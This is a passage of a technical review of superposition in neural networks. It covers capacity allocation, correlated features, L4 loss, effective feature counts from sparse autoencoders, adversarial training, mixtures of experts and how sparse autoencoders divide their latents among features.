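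If all features are equally important and every pair has the same covariance c, with c at least 0, sharing dimensions lowers the loss when k/(1 + c) is above 3. For features that are +a or −a when active, k/(1 + c) equals 1/q, where q is the probability that one feature is active given that another is. These features should therefore share dimensions only if q is below ⅓. If they are independent, q is just their frequency, which gives the earlier threshold. But suppose they all belong to a topic that comes up on 2% of inputs, and each is active on half of those inputs. Each feature is then active on only 1% of all inputs, but q is ½, so the best embedding gives dedicated dimensions to as many features as fit.

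If the covariances differ from pair to pair, a researcher can estimate them from data and minimize the loss over W numerically. In the resulting W, features that rarely occur together should tend to share a block.

### Words that help to reconstruct one another

The sign condition above rules out ordinary correlation, in which the value of one feature predicts the value of another. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words. They recorded which words appeared in each passage as a list of zeros and ones, then trained the ReLU autoencoder to reconstruct these lists through a narrow layer.

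Their explanation starts with a linear autoencoder. If the features vary together in only D independent directions, the best D-dimensional network projects the data onto those directions and reconstructs every feature exactly, with a bias accounting for the averages. Feature i supplies n_i x_i of its own reconstruction, and interference from the other features supplies the remaining (1 − n_i)x_i. The rows of W can be perpendicular and of length 1 in this solution, and n_i is then also the feature's capacity. The network can therefore reconstruct a feature with a capacity of 0.1 perfectly, with 90% of the signal coming from interference. Capacity understates the accuracy of the readout here because it can be interpreted as a squared correlation only when the features are uncorrelated.

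The projection also has a smaller total squared weight. Filtering out interference with the ReLU requires a vector of about length 1 for every represented feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of represented features. In the projection, they add up to D. Narrow layers and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, therefore favor the projection.

Prieto and colleagues saw the switch between the two solutions in a small network with 12 features correlated in a cycle. The ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would, when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten.

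In the text networks, words with related meanings clustered at a width of 200. The clusters faded at a width of 800, but adding weight decay brought them back. The months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance even though none of their vectors were perpendicular.

How well a network reconstructs a feature can depend heavily on context. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network's reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved it in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

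A researcher can use the same comparison to check whether capacity is a fair measure of a feature's accuracy. If the network reconstructs the feature better in natural inputs than when it appears alone, some of the interference is useful, and the formula wrongly counts all of it as noise. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when filtering or useful interference dominates, so there is no corrected formula for the shares yet.

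### A loss that punishes large errors more heavily

The choice of loss can determine whether features share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1.

An earlier version of this task seemed to produce sharing under squared error. Shi and colleagues recount that Bhagat and colleagues traced its low loss to a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed the features into one another's targets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed that connection.

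With squared error, the network computed 50 features almost perfectly and ignored the other 50. When the researchers used the fourth power of the error instead, known as L⁴ loss, the network computed all 100 about equally well. They measured how unevenly the error was spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. It equals 1 when half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five exponents they tried between 2.5 and 8. Computing half the features perfectly and ignoring the rest gave an L⁴ loss about 28 times that of the trained solution.

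The features in this experiment have a kurtosis of 90, far above 3, so the squared model would give each of them half a dimension. The squared-error network did not do this. High kurtosis therefore isn't enough to make features share dimensions when a network must produce a separate output for each feature.

A small calculation suggests why the exponent in the loss matters. Suppose that omitting a feature causes an error of 1 on one output, while representing it causes errors of 0.2 on 30 other outputs. Under squared error, omitting the feature adds 1 to the loss and representing it adds 30 × 0.04 = 1.2. Under the fourth power, omitting it still adds 1, but representing it adds only 30 × 0.0016 = 0.048. Spreading neurons over all the features lowers the loss when many small errors add less to it than a few large ones.

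The researchers also found that each feature in the L⁴ network activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. The network's outputs for active features were about 19% too low, which kept leakage into other outputs small. Shared features in the squared model have shortened vectors for a similar reason.

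It is less certain that ignoring half the features is optimal under squared error. The feature-by-feature comparison of errors used only inputs where the feature was positive, so it left out leakage into inactive outputs. Starting squared-error training from the L⁴ weights would help settle this. If the network moved steadily back to serving 50 features, the shared solution would not even be a local optimum.

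### Shared neurons in a network with room to spare

A neuron can respond to several features even when dimensions are not scarce. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) found such neurons in networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. In a toy model, one can use the capacities to distinguish this accidental sharing from sharing that has other causes.

Suppose a network has three features and three neurons. If features 1 and 2 both use neuron 1, with opposite signs, and feature 3 uses neuron 2, the capacities are ½, ½ and 1. They total 2 rather than 3 because neuron 3 is unused. If the features are instead perpendicular but rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron may look polysemantic, but each capacity is 1 and the total is 3. When dimensions are scarce and the network uses them efficiently, the total equals the number of dimensions, which is smaller than the number of features.

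Initialization can change the outcome even when the capacity budget stays the same. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks initialized with negative biases ended up with more monosemantic neurons than networks initialized with biases around zero. Adding neurons increased the number of monosemantic neurons, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature and then fell. Longer training might have reduced that decline.

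A researcher who repeats the training with other seeds, as suggested earlier, should therefore vary the starting biases too. If the features no longer share dimensions after a different start at the same width, the limit on dimensions didn't require them to share.

### When nobody knows the features

The capacity formula requires the embedding vector of every feature, and nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. In an online discussion of their paper, a reader asked Scherlis and colleagues how to find out whether networks trained on real data follow the theory. They replied that the approach should work one layer at a time. Once the features are known, a researcher can calculate how the loss changes with each one's capacity. They said the main difficulty was identifying the features.

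A reader suggested using marginal values to find features. An optimizer could search over combinations of input values, such as image pixels, for the direction with the most extreme return to capacity, adjust the network for that direction, and repeat. Researchers would then not have to list all the features in advance. One author thought the idea worth trying but warned that the search might find a mixture of several features that makes better use of capacity than any real feature.

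The warning holds in the squared model. Suppose there are two independent features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron reads one feature, it explains half of the target's variance. If it reads their sum, scaled appropriately, it explains (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the variance, which is 80% at a kurtosis of 9. The two options are equal at a kurtosis of 3. Above 3, which is also when superposition is favored, a search for the most valuable direction would fail because it would choose the mixture over either feature.

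A search therefore needs a criterion besides usefulness. Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool, use sparsity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a larger set of units, called latents, while keeping most of them inactive on any one input. Each latent has a direction in the layer, which a researcher could use as an estimated embedding vector.

The resulting capacities would depend on how good the estimates are. We can't use the budget to check the estimates, because it holds for any list of directions.

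### Counting features by their activity

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer represents in total. They added up each latent's activation over many inputs and divided by the sum for all latents, which gives a share p_i. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

F is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the latents' shares of activity. If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100. If a few latents account for most of the activity, F is much smaller than the number of active latents. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but F was 5,600.

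To test the measure F, the researchers trained 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. Their estimates of F from the activations alone had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. In a separate test, F leveled off as they enlarged the autoencoder, provided the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder kept splitting features into finer pieces. They therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way instead of treating it as a literal count.

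F is not a measure of capacity, as three simple arrangements show. The table assumes that the autoencoder finds the true features.

| Arrangement of four features | Total capacity | Effective features F |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron each, equally active | 4 | 4 |
| One neuron each, with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the activity | 4 | 2.56 |
| Two opposite pairs in two neurons, equally active | 2 | 4 |

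F depends only on how activity divides among the latents, whereas capacity depends on the angles and lengths of the embedding vectors. Unlike total capacity, F can exceed the number of neurons. F is also a single number for a whole layer, so it can't show which features have their own dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues used F to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to such alterations, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition. But F rose to as much as twice its original value in image classifiers that distinguished two classes, and fell by up to 60% in those that distinguished ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain effective features and narrower ones to lose them.

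The researchers call these regimes abundance, where a network has room to add features that help it resist attacks, and scarcity, where it has to drop some features. Their data include exceptions, such as networks in which mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) showed which features a network drops when it has too few dimensions for all of them. The toy model compressed 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 dimensions. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped no features at the two sparsest levels.

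The allocation rule could explain this. With Elimadi's settings, the permitted alteration had a length of around 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore overwhelm a weak feature's signal, which made representing it less useful and reduced its best share to zero. The experiment had five features per dimension, so it covers only scarcity and doesn't contradict the increases that Bereska and colleagues found in wide networks.

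### Separate budgets for experts

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of the model's smaller networks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) measured capacity, also called feature dimensionality, separately for each expert in toy models. With E experts of m dimensions each, the total capacity was close to E × m, so the experts used their dimensions as fully as a single network of the same total size.

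That space was divided differently. Each expert has its own budget, and features in different experts don't interfere. A feature can also appear in several experts, so its shares can add up to more than 1. In networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the single network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the dimensions were split among 4, 10 and 20 experts. The sudden changes between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension also became more gradual.

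Routing may reduce sharing because it makes features less sparse among the inputs an expert receives. Suppose a uniformly distributed feature is active on 2% of inputs, and the router sends all of those inputs to one of 20 equally busy experts. The feature is then active on 40% of that expert's inputs, and its kurtosis there falls from 90 to 4.5. This explanation interprets the result using the squared model, and Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test it.

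Real language models show some evidence of the same effect. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept, whereas single neurons in ordinary models did poorly. That test measures how well concepts line up with neurons, which depends on how the features are rotated relative to the neurons as well as on how much the features overlap.

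### Dividing latents among features

Sparse autoencoders have a budget of their own, the number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how training divides N latents among the features of a layer. If feature i occurs with frequency p_i and gets n_i latents (n_i is a count here, not a squared length), the problem is to

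minimize p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + …

subject to n_1 + n_2 + … = N.

Dividing an autoencoder's latents among features is the same kind of problem as dividing dimensions among them, except that a feature can use more than one latent. If each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent represents it completely, and an autoencoder with N latents assigns one to each of the N most frequent features. But some features vary along a curve or surface, called a manifold. For example, a layer might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle. An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering such a circle with dozens of latents that each respond to a short arc.

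The rule of equal marginal values shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α) and a loss that falls as n^−β.

1. The marginal value of a latent is proportional to p_i n_i^−(1+β). Setting it equal for all features makes n_i proportional to i^−(1+α)/(1+β).
2. If β is larger than α, these allocations fall slowly with i, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
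3. If β is smaller than α, they fall so quickly that the most common features keep a fixed fraction of all the latents. The number of features found then grows only as N^(1+β)/(1+α). With α = 1 and β = ½, ten times as many latents find only 5.6 times as many features.

In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many of the latents. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, because nobody has measured α and β for real features. When their artificial manifolds also varied in distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping, which would keep one manifold from taking up so many.

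The analysis assumes that each latent responds to only one feature. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when features are often active together, even if they aren't positively correlated. Latents can then respond to more than one feature, and the number of latents per feature no longer has a clear meaning.

### Making returns to capacity increase

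If diminishing returns cause features to share dimensions, changing the returns might stop the sharing. In the same online discussion, a reader suggested fine-tuning a trained network with a loss that removes the diminishing returns for the features the network has learned. The authors agreed that increasing returns should produce monosemantic neurons, but they didn't know what to add to the loss because they had no general definition of capacity for different architectures and losses.

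In the squared model, a suitable addition to the loss is a penalty μC_i(1 − C_i) for each feature, which is zero at capacities of 0 and 1 and largest at ½. Suppose two features of importance 1 share one dimension at a kurtosis of 9. If μ is 15, the total loss is lowest when one feature gets the whole dimension and the other gets none. The original part of the loss then rises from 3.2 to 8.

Applying this to a language model would require knowing its features. If an automated search returned mixtures of features instead, the penalty could push the network toward giving each mixture its own dimension.

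Changing the architecture avoids that difficulty. Scherlis and colleagues suggested looking for designs that produce smaller blocks, which are easier to interpret. Mixtures of experts also reduce sharing, though the toy versions had somewhat higher losses than a single network of the same size, a gap that narrowed as the number of experts grew. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Kong and colleagues that splits neurons into several, each with fewer connections, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy on logical tasks. Because the method adds neurons, it increases the available capacity and leaves open what happens at a fixed width.

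The paper suggests that reducing polysemanticity at a fixed width might hurt performance, and the squared model gives an idea of how much. Preventing features from sharing dimensions raises the loss more when the features are sparser. In the earlier example with five features and two dimensions, it roughly doubles the loss at a kurtosis of 9 and multiplies it by more than five at a kurtosis of 33.
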